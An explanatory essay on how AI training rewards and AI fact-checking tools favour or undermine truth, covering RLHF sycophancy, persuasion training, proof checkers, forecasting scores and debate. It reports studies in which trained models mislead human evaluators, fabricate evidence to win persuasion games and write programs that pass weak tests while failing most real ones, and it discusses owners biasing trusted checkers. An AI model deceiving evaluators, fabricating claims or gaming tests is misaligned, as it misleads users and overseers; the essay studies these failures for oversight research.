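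Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when developers train on such scores. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user who is wrong. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. Under that penalty, ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each answer $y$ by $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ measures how hard the developer optimises, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

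Suppose a user states a false belief and the untrained model agrees 20% of the time. If raters prefer agreement to correction in 60% of comparisons, the reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, and each unit of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

| Optimisation ($\beta$) | Model agrees, if 60% of ratings favour agreement | Model agrees, if 60% of ratings favour correction |
|---|---|---|
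| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Training on approval therefore amplifies whatever bias the raters have, towards the truth or away from it. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

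The reward models favoured correction on the rest, so they favour the truth overall. But on a large group of questions, more optimisation makes the model worse. When Shapira and colleagues drew more candidate replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward already favoured it and fell on the others. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model endorses a false belief. This requires someone to know which beliefs are false, and raters get this wrong when they share the user's mistake.

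### Wrong answers that convince more people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had already measured the effect on people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgments.

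| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Questions; reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs; two simple tests, chosen to resemble human checking | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

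After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but barely more of them were correct. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and it invented more plausible evidence.

The most useful result comes from a control experiment in which Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy improved, and the wrong outputs misled people far less often than after training on approval. On the reading questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing because the training had not rewarded them, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The models had only 7 billion parameters and are now old, but the comparison changes the reward while keeping the training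 method the same, so it isolates the effect of approval well.

### Rewarding persuasion directly

A reward for changing people's minds is purely a reward for approval. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied it in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each model argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation. Another model with web access checked 466,769 factual claims from more than 91,000 conversations. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

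The researchers tried two kinds of training. In one, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The other used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion the most.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
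|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 points, not significant | +4.9 points |
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 points over a basic prompt, averaged across studies | −16 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with other prompts |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

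The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A tenfold increase in pre-training computation was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points, and tailoring arguments to the individual added 0.4. In a follow-up a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The number of factual claims predicted persuasion best. When prompted to use facts, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. That is roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

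The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that false ones added to persuasion. A model under pressure to supply many facts probably runs short of true ones, and a reward for persuasion doesn't penalise false ones. The study can't measure whether true positions have an advantage, since most of the positions were political opinions with no agreed right answer.

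Fabrication did seem to increase the models' reward in a courtroom game. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), small models acted as prosecutors in cases drawn from trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by another language model. The reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's probability of convicting. Unlike the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, these prosecutors could lie.

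After 100 training steps against a juror who began 10% convinced, the models made more than six fabricated claims per game, up from about one. The increase carried over to games about selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which the models had not trained on. False information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to "update your belief" were among the tactics most strongly associated with conviction, but so were logical appeals, and the reward did not depend on which of these the models used. The links between tactics and conviction are correlations, and people may be harder to fool than the model that played the juror.

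The trained prosecutors also became worse at recognising that the evidence did not support their fabrications, so some of the increase came from confusion rather than deceit. Teaching them to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. A combination of instructions, honest examples and a penalty for misleading tactics worked best. The penalty was practical because another model could compare each claim with the list of evidence, which made part of the reward checkable.

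Training on persuasion does not always produce a better persuader. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the same model before that stage, while further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added almost nothing. These results are nearly the reverse of those in the British study, but the designs differ too much to say why. Participants read single texts instead of having conversations, and the training pairs came from an existing collection of rated arguments, not from live exchanges.

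### How a proof checker decides

A formal proof checker takes the decision away from the listener. Lean, the system behind many recent AI proofs, is a programming language for mathematics. Checking a proof in Lean takes four steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement, usually with definitions from a shared library called Mathlib.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof in the same language.
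3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, most of which an ordinary written proof would leave out.
4. A small program called the kernel tests every step against fixed rules. It accepts the proof only if each step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier accepted results, and together they establish the formal statement.

Take $2 + 2 = 4$. Write $S(n)$ for the number after $n$, so that 2 is $S(S(0))$. Addition has two rules: $a + 0 = a$, and $a + S(b) = S(a + b)$. Then

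$$2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4.$$

Each of the first three equals signs applies one rule of addition, and the last applies the definition of 4. A program can confirm all of them by matching symbols. A proof of $2 + 2 = 5$, however well written, would need a step that no rule permits. The kernel doesn't receive the author's identity, reputation or motives as input, so it returns the same result whoever submits the proof. If the axioms are consistent and the software works, $q = 0$ for statements the axioms refute. The success rate $p$ for true statements can still be low, because somebody has to find the proof first.

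In December 2026, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are rules that move the points of an infinite-dimensional space without stretching any distance by more than a fixed factor. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such operator on a Hilbert space, where lengths and angles behave much as they do in ordinary geometry, must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point alone, into itself. Claude showed that the answer is no by constructing an operator that does not.

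Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the proof, which passed three checkers written in different programming languages. The theorem depends on 55,855 definitions and results, which use only Lean's three standard axioms and contain no placeholders for missing steps. The auditors also tested whether the checks could fail. When they withheld one axiom, a checker rejected the proof. When they deleted the word "closed" from the problem, which makes the claimed result false, the proof no longer passed.

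Two preprints from 2023 had reached the opposite conclusion. One was by Per Enflo, who had published a famous counterexample for the broader class of Banach spaces in 1987. Raters who went by reputation would have had good reason to side with Enflo, but the kernel checked only the steps of the proof.

Proof checkers are software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a flaw in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, which let a tiny, invalid proof of the theorem pass. Anthropic's agents had completed the genuine formal proof, which was 13 million lines long. The audit of the invariant subspace proof used version 4.34.1, released after the flaw was fixed. Separately written checkers are less likely to share a bug. Such a flaw would matter more in training than in ordinary mathematics, because reinforcement learning strengthens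 any output that earns the reward, including one that exploits a bug by accident.

### Forecasts scored by later events

Few claims about the world have proofs, but many have a date by which everyone will know the answer. If a forecaster gives probability $f$ to an event, the Brier score is

$$(f - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain is 70% likely.

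| Forecast | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast does best. For any belief $b$, the expected score is

$$b(1-b) + (f-b)^2,$$

which is lowest when $f = b$. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The first term also rewards knowledge. If better research could divide the 70% days equally into days with a 90% chance of rain and days with a 50% chance, the expected score would fall from 0.21 to 0.17. Simply rewarding forecasters for being on the right side of 50% would not have this effect on honesty. Someone with a 70% belief would earn the same by saying 51% or 100%, which is why, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) explains, a reward for correctness alone does not penalise overconfidence.

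In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. The model saw each question once, in date order, with news from before the forecast. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven of its forecasts scored 0.190 (lower is better), while OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. Market prices did much better than both, at 0.151.

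A scoring rule that is proper in theory may not stay proper during training. One common training algorithm divides the rewards for each question by their spread, which shrinks the penalty for a rare, confident mistake. When Turtel and colleagues used that algorithm, 39% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division cut the share to 8%. However, the model then sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so they had to add penalties for that.

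Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a model search for its own evidence during training. After training on 2,113 questions, its calibration error, the typical gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.185 to 0.128. They report that it beat every frontier model they tested, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 was small (0.254 against 0.256, where lower is better), and the test had only 265 questions. Answering 50% every time would have beaten both models, and the market scored about 0.19 on the same questions. The training clearly improved the model's calibration, but it is much less clear that the model learned to find useful evidence.

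Another problem with old questions is that their answers are already on the internet, and a model that finds one earns nearly the full reward without forecasting anything. Afifi and colleagues therefore blocked betting sites, removed material from after the forecast date and had another model inspect whatever was left. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by training on questions that are still open and giving the reward once the outcomes are known. Either way, the method works only for questions that resolve soon enough to train on, so it can't be used to score claims about the climate in 2100 or the causes of the First World War.

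### Answers that agree with each other

For questions that no test can settle, some researchers look for consistent answers. Burns and colleagues began this line of work in 2022 by searching a model's internal activity for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. A pattern that marks every truth as false and every falsehood as true meets this condition equally well.

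Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, extended the idea to whole sets of answers:

1. Label about eight statements true or false at random.
2. Pick another statement and ask the model which label best fits the existing ones.
3. Resolve contradictions, for instance if two different answers to the same sum are both marked true.
4. Keep the change if it improves the overall score. If it doesn't, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
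5. Repeat, then train the model on the finished labels.

The score is

$$U = \alpha P - I,$$

where $P$ measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, $I$ counts contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance. No correct answers enter the procedure. Even so, training on these labels worked about as well as training on the correct ones for common misconceptions and school mathematics. In a test of whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, the method reached 80% accuracy, against 60% for people.

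This works because the pre-trained model already has a good concept of mathematical correctness, and correct labels fit that concept best. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a similar theoretical account, in which consistency favours the description of the data that is simplest for the pre-trained model. The advantage for truth therefore comes from pre-training. Wen and colleagues showed this limit by testing their method on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects good poetry with the sun.

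A consistent error would be worse than an arbitrary preference. Slocum and colleagues' model applied its false baking temperature across different tasks, so a search for consistency would probably have confirmed the mistake. Krestnikov's results suggest the same problem, because the small models showed no preference for the truth over one consistent false rule.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on three kinds of harder dataset. In some, a feature other than truth stood out more. In others, true and false examples were unevenly mixed, or some questions had no definite answer. No method did reliably well on any of the three kinds, and combining methods helped only partly. These difficulties are common in real questions but were absent from earlier tests, so the earlier results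 were probably too optimistic.

### Gaps in a check

A proof checker certifies only the formal statement, which may differ from what readers think it means. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the question people care about. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement matched the one in Mathlib. For the invariant subspace problem, Go Check Yourself confirmed that the statement concerned Hilbert spaces, since a counterexample for Banach spaces would only have repeated a result from the 1980s.

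The certificate doesn't extend to the written argument either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up, and found that the two do not correspond. An AI system that has to produce something Lean will accept may change the argument while formalising it. The formal theorem can still be correct, but the kernel checked only the code, so Lean's acceptance of it doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

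Ordinary tests leave larger gaps. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, a program earned the misleading reward automatically by passing the two simplest tests for its problem. One program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the full set. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which left evaluators more dependent on testing. Rewarding the model for passing the whole set, about 34 tests per problem, made its programs more accurate. If each faulty program had an independent 60% chance of passing each test, two tests would miss 36% of faulty programs and 34 would miss almost none. But training undermines this independence because it favours the faults that the tests overlook.

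Whoever chooses the questions also decides what a model learns. Afifi and colleagues kept only questions on which bettors had staked at least $5,000 and the market price was between 10% and 90%. About three quarters of the training questions concerned politics, cryptocurrency and finance. The researchers and bettors made these choices, which were sensible, but the Brier score does not evaluate them. Researchers could use the same score to train a model to predict floods or to predict which dissidents will attend a protest. A tobacco company could also make the kind of selection Harford described by training a well-calibrated model on every cause of lung cancer except smoking.

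## AI tools that help the listener check claims

A reward shapes a model during training, but once the model is in use, a lot depends on whom it helps. A persuasion model helps a speaker who has already decided what the listener should believe, while a fact-checker, a second opinion or a forecasting aid helps the listener decide. Someone promoting a false claim wants a high $q$, but a listener wants a large truth advantage. The same model can do either job, so the difference lies in who chooses its target and who can stop using it if it fails.

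The research organisation Forethought has argued for listener-side tools since 2024. Its *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes measuring "asymmetric persuasion", which is how well an AI can persuade people of true things compared with how well it can persuade them of anything. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes possible products, including notes that add context to misleading pages anywhere on the web, track records for public figures, and a way to trace any claim back to its sources. Its *Project ideas* (2024) relays Tom Davidson's proposal to train a model to point out symmetric arguments, which persuade people whether or not the conclusion is true. Developers could test the model on questions with known answers, then use it on questions without them.

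The case that these tools favour the truth needs four premises:

1. The listener wants an accurate answer.
2. The tool usually gives one.
3. The listener can tell good tools from bad ones.
4. The people who need the tools can get them.

### What people want from a checker

Users of the social network X can reply to a post and ask the AI assistant Grok whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted about 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant, between February and September 2025.

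People often ask about things that are true. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) sampled requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Grok gave a true-or-false verdict on 19,042 of the posts users asked about and judged 51.4% of them true. Community Notes, the system in which X's users write and rate corrections, may display only notes that call a post misleading, so it can't help people who doubt an accurate post. Contributors still wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample. A system that only debunks may also make people more suspicious generally. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments in which fact-checking reduced belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible, so that $p$ fell along with $q$.

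Some people who ask for a fact-check aren't looking for an answer. A language model classed 24% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, and some users tag Grok only to mock whoever wrote the post. People also prefer checkers from their own side. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) let people choose between two fact-checking chatbots after showing them examples of the news outlets each one used. Among liberals, 89% chose the left-leaning chatbot, and among conservatives, 64% chose the right-leaning one. They may still have cared about accuracy, since most people think their own side's outlets are the accurate ones.

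A tool that serves its user faithfully can still work against the truth if the user wants to avoid it. Forethought warns that people may ask their assistants to shield them from being persuaded of views they now find reprehensible, some of which may be correct. The speculative fiction piece *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* describes AI helping people keep false beliefs indefinitely.

### Accuracy and the effect of mistakes

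Voting rules are a fair test of accuracy because the right answers are on record. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) graded chatbots on questions about voting in the United States. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while Muse Spark, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3 scored between 61% and 66%. Overall, 12% of answers could have seriously misled a voter, and another 16% were accurate but left out something important, such as a deadline.

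Political claims are harder. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models struggled on their own and did better when given evidence that someone had selected for them, but such evidence is least likely to exist for a new claim. Professional fact-checkers also disagree with each other about many political claims. In one version of *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok's replies matched a human fact-checker's rating 54.5% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched each other 64% of the time. Wack and Warren quote newer figures of 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% for the fact-checkers.

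He and colleagues measured how a checker's mistakes affect its users. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and then rated their trust in the headline again. The chatbots used GPT-5.1 with web search and gave the correct verdict on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot and the kind of headline.

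| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

With true headlines, a wrong verdict moved people about as far as a right one. So, leaving aside the cases the chatbot called unverifiable, a checker increases trust in true headlines only if it is right about them more than half the time. To reduce trust in false headlines, it needs to be right only 24% to 37% of the time, because people partly resisted being told that a false headline was true. The chatbots were well above both thresholds. Even at the lowest accuracy recorded, they were at least five times as likely to give a verdict of "true"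 for a true headline as for a false one. But the false headlines all came from fact-checking sites, and the chatbots had instructions to cite such sites where they could, so they would probably do worse on a claim that nobody had checked.

ChatGPT 3.5, an older model, fell below the threshold. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment it recognised 90% of the false headlines, but was unsure about 65% of the true ones and wrong about another 20%. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), who ran the experiment, found in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* that such checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the model catches most of the false ones.

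### Choosing which tool to trust

People could avoid unreliable fact-checkers if they knew which ones they were. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants learned to distrust an unreliable AI advisor only when they found out the correct answers, which users of a fact-checker seldom do. Grok's answers are not easy to check, since only 30% of those in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link.

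Many people who don't know a fact-checker's track record judge it by its brand. Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional ones had in other studies. When participants knew which model had written the check, their responses to Grok split along party lines, but their responses to Perplexity did not. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 people talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling participants in a short message that ChatGPT was biased against their side made it less persuasive. A politician can make that accusation against an accurate tool as easily as against a biased one, so attacking a checker's reputation is a symmetric weapon.

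Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) argues that as AI takes over research and software development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. Forethought expects the main difficulty to be getting people to trust the right ones, and making sure the tools are accurate where accuracy is hard to verify. At present, a good misinformation tracker needs editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. Computing power is more evenly spread, so automation could remove an advantage that honest builders now have.

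How serious this is depends on the subject. A forecasting tool builds up a public record as events occur. In philosophy and other conceptual work, people are poor judges of whether an explanation has made something clearer or merely feels satisfying, so training on what they find helpful could produce a persuasive tool instead of an accurate one. Forethought calls the result "epistemic misalignment" if nobody notices. Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in AI debate, had already raised the same concern about training. Developers can use ordinary raters to test whether a model is persuasive, but they need experts to check whether its explanation is correct. Barnes also imagined companies tuning automatic corrections according to how well they change readers' minds, which would turn the checker into a persuasion model with experts and authorities choosing its targets.

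Community Notes offers a partial answer by displaying a corrective note only if raters with different political views find it helpful. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had an AI system write 1,614 notes over three months and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all marked the AI notes helpful more often than the human ones. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among centrists and smaller towards the extremes, and it was small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. Helpfulness ratings are still a form of approval, so they don't guarantee accuracy. The display rule blocks notes that flatter only one side, but it can let through a mistake that both sides share.

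### Cost and access

Forethought estimates that a tool which checked everything a person read for misleading rhetoric would process 600 sentences an hour. At five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call, that is 3 million tokens an hour, which would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars. A note on a single social media post would cost between one and ten cents, and all of the post's readers could share it. At late-2025 prices, therefore, only shared checks are cheap. They are best suited to claims with large audiences and don't cover what a persuasion model tells one person in a private conversation.

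Access can also change without notice. Anyone could ask Grok for a check during the period Wack and Warren studied, but X now limits answers to paying subscribers at busy times. Free and instant checks may displace slower ones. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports an analysis by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that people requested, wrote and rated fewer Community Notes in the three months after Grok's launch on X than expected from earlier trends.

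### Events that are still unfolding

People most want a fact-checker just after a shocking event, when little evidence is available to check claims against. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how Grok struggled while large amounts of fake and recycled footage were circulating. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* considers Grok right more often than wrong across many posts, but strongly advises against relying on it for a single fast-moving story.

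Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether AI can counter conspiracy theories soon after the events they concern. The first experiment took place 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, with 472 people who held a conspiracy theory about it. The second took place 6 to 8 days after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042 people. Participants read a list of 15 facts, talked to Google's Gemini, which had instructions to talk them out of the theory, or debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions. On a 100-point scale, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the conversation about pets in the first experiment and 7.5 points more in the second. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief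 by 5.6 and 6.5 points more.

The method of persuasion matters more here than the size of the effect. The public knew almost nothing about the man who shot at Trump, and in conversations about him Gemini relied less on facts and reasoning than it did with older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution, recommended credible sources and asked questions that prompted reflection. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in those conversations Gemini argued much as it did about the older theories.

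Appeals to caution would work just as well against a true theory. In the week after the Watergate burglary, a chatbot could have told people, truthfully, that nobody had evidence of a cover-up by President Nixon. Costello and colleagues hope that debunking would fail against a real conspiracy, at least where evidence of it was available, but neither experiment tested this. Lowering people's confidence still helps on average if most such theories are false. That benefit comes from the rarity of true conspiracy theories, not from any ability to detect them, as with the inspector who approves every widget.

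Trust in the official account rose by about 5 points after the debunking conversations about Kirk, compared with the conversations about pets. It did not reliably rise in the Trump experiment, when there was no clear official account to trust. So the conversations seem to have made people less suspicious without making them believe whatever the authorities said. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had talked to the debunker were less likely to think that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden, but the follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no such effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, Gemini wrongly told people that he had not been murdered.

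### When the owner of a trusted checker bends it

Suppose that a checker confirms 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 9, so a listener who starts at 50% should end up 90% confident. The company that owns the checker then changes the system prompt so that it confirms everything the company says about the safety of its own products. On that subject the checker now confirms true and false claims alike, so the ratio is 1, but a listener who doesn't know about the change will still end up 90% confident. The company gains more from this change if the checker was more accurate beforehand. If the checker had confirmed 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, its ratio would have been 7/3, and the listener would end up only 70% confident in a false safety claim.

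This differs from ordinary persuasion, where listeners can be wary of the speaker. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a salesman is the wrong picture of a persuasive AI, because it will be in people's interest to believe the AI. Barnes described how an assistant could prove right about everyday matters that its user can verify, so that the user comes to rely on it for matters they can't. Forethought worries about "trust lock-in", in which a widely trusted tool keeps recommending itself and disparaging its rivals, so that people stay with it even when better ones exist.

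The philosopher Dan Williams is more optimistic. Hvylya's *Musk tried to build an anti-woke AI* reports his argument that a person can spread misinformation to admirers on social media with few consequences, but an unreliable chatbot would lose users. AI companies compete for customers of every political persuasion, which pushes even Musk's company towards accuracy. This is a good reason to expect chatbots to be accurate in general, but a much weaker reason to expect accuracy on the few subjects where the owner has a strong interest in the answer.

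Such a narrow change would be hard to notice and would give customers comparing chatbots no reason to leave. If the checker is normally right 90% of the time, and its owner biases it on 1% of questions so that it gets only half of those right, its overall accuracy falls to 89.6%. An auditor testing it on 1,000 random questions would expect 896 right answers instead of 900, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 9.

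Auditors therefore need tests aimed at the owner's interests. In the "flip tests" that Forethought proposes, an auditor gives the AI pairs of cases that differ only in whether they concern the developer or a rival, then checks whether the answers consistently differ. These tests can expose a small bias with few questions, but only if the auditor guesses which subject the bias affects. Forethought also wants tools whose workings outsiders can inspect. Governments or opposition parties with their own AI expertise could repeat parts of the developer's work, while everyone else would have to rely on someone they trust. X already publishes the notes and ratings behind Community Notes, so users moving from Community Notes to Grok are replacing a checker that outsiders can audit with one that outsiders mostly can't audit.

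Asking a second checker with a different owner is the simplest protection against a biased one. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts both had rated, and each conflict gave users a reason to look further. The listener's own judgement can serve the same purpose if it is independent. *Beyond AI advice* finds that combining separate human and AI judgements can be more accurate than giving people the AI's advice and letting them decide. This can expose a biased checker only if people remain able to judge for themselves.

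Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, found some evidence that help from an AI may not make people better at judging news on their own. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI and then judged new items alone. The AI's help improved their accuracy by 21% on average, but their accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3% between the first session and the fourth week. The study was small, and another measure of unaided accuracy, taken before each discussion, did not change significantly. Rani and colleagues had also removed the 6 items out of 55 that the AI got wrong, so participants never had a chance to catch it in a mistake.

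## Whether the distinction can guide research

A researcher who starts a project usually can't know who will end up using the result. If one method helps people who are right more than people who are wrong, and another helps both equally, it seems safer to work on the asymmetric one. The argument for making this a rule has four premises:

1. Some methods have a truth advantage that experiments can measure.
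2. The advantage survives stronger models and deliberate attempts to defeat it.
3. Methods that favour the truth also favour legitimate users.
4. A researcher's choice of project changes which methods people build, or when.

The rule needs all four, and the premise about legitimate users is the weakest.

### Accurate parts in a slanted system

Measurements show that several methods favour the truth. Lean accepts almost no false theorems, and in the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, debunking a conspiracy theory produced large changes of mind about twice as often as promoting one did. But these results come from testing a single component on questions chosen by someone who did not care what the answer was, and in ordinary use the person choosing the questions often cares a great deal.

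Suppose a ministry buys a fact-checker that never makes a mistake. In one month the opposition newspapers and the state newspapers each print 100 claims about the government, and 30 of the opposition's claims are false. The ministry runs the checker only on the opposition papers and publishes the results, and many readers conclude that the opposition papers are less reliable than the state ones. The results would have been the same if the state papers had printed 5 false claims or 80. The checker has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$ for single claims, but the system as a whole has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the conclusion that readers draw.

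The ministry only had to choose what to check, without tampering with the checker, as the tobacco companies did when they paid for accurate research into other causes of disease. A good reputation makes this easier. The wiki entry *Asymmetric institution* mentions a halo effect, in which people trust an institution on subjects outside its expertise, and readers might similarly trust an accurate checker on questions it never examined.

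A system can also be better than its parts, as when two nearly symmetric persuaders produce a debate that favours the truth. So measuring a component doesn't settle whether the whole will be better or worse. Researchers have to test the arrangement that people will use, including who picks the questions and who sees the answers. In the ministry's case, drawing the claims at random from all the newspapers would make the results informative again. A developer can build such a rule into a tool, but the owner can usually remove it.

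### Whether the advantage lasts

Repeated attempts can wear down a truth advantage. If a false answer has one chance in a thousand of passing a check, then $q$ is 0.1% for a single attempt. If somebody can submit $n$ different false answers, with independent chances, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n,$$

which is 63% for 1,000 attempts. A training run makes far more attempts than that, and it strengthens whatever passes. With an error rate of one in a billion, 1,000 attempts would succeed about once in a million runs. A check that is good enough for a careful human author may therefore be useless as a reward, and the important comparison is between its error rate and the number of attempts it will face.

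Proof checkers do best by this standard, because a stronger model can fool the kernel only by finding a bug in it. The evidence on debate is mixed. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* reports a small experiment with 100 school mathematics problems. Versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek v3 argued, and the weaker GPT-4o mini judged. Some of the arguing models had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate gave the largest reward for arguing for the true answer rather than the false one, and this advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive. It did not grow in consultancy, where the judge could talk to a single model. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge decide without help, apparently because the conversation gave the model more chances to mislead the judge.

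That is encouraging for debate, but the models were from 2024 and lied only because the experimenters told them to. In the Gemini experiment, which trained a critic to win, debate's advantage held up only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write.

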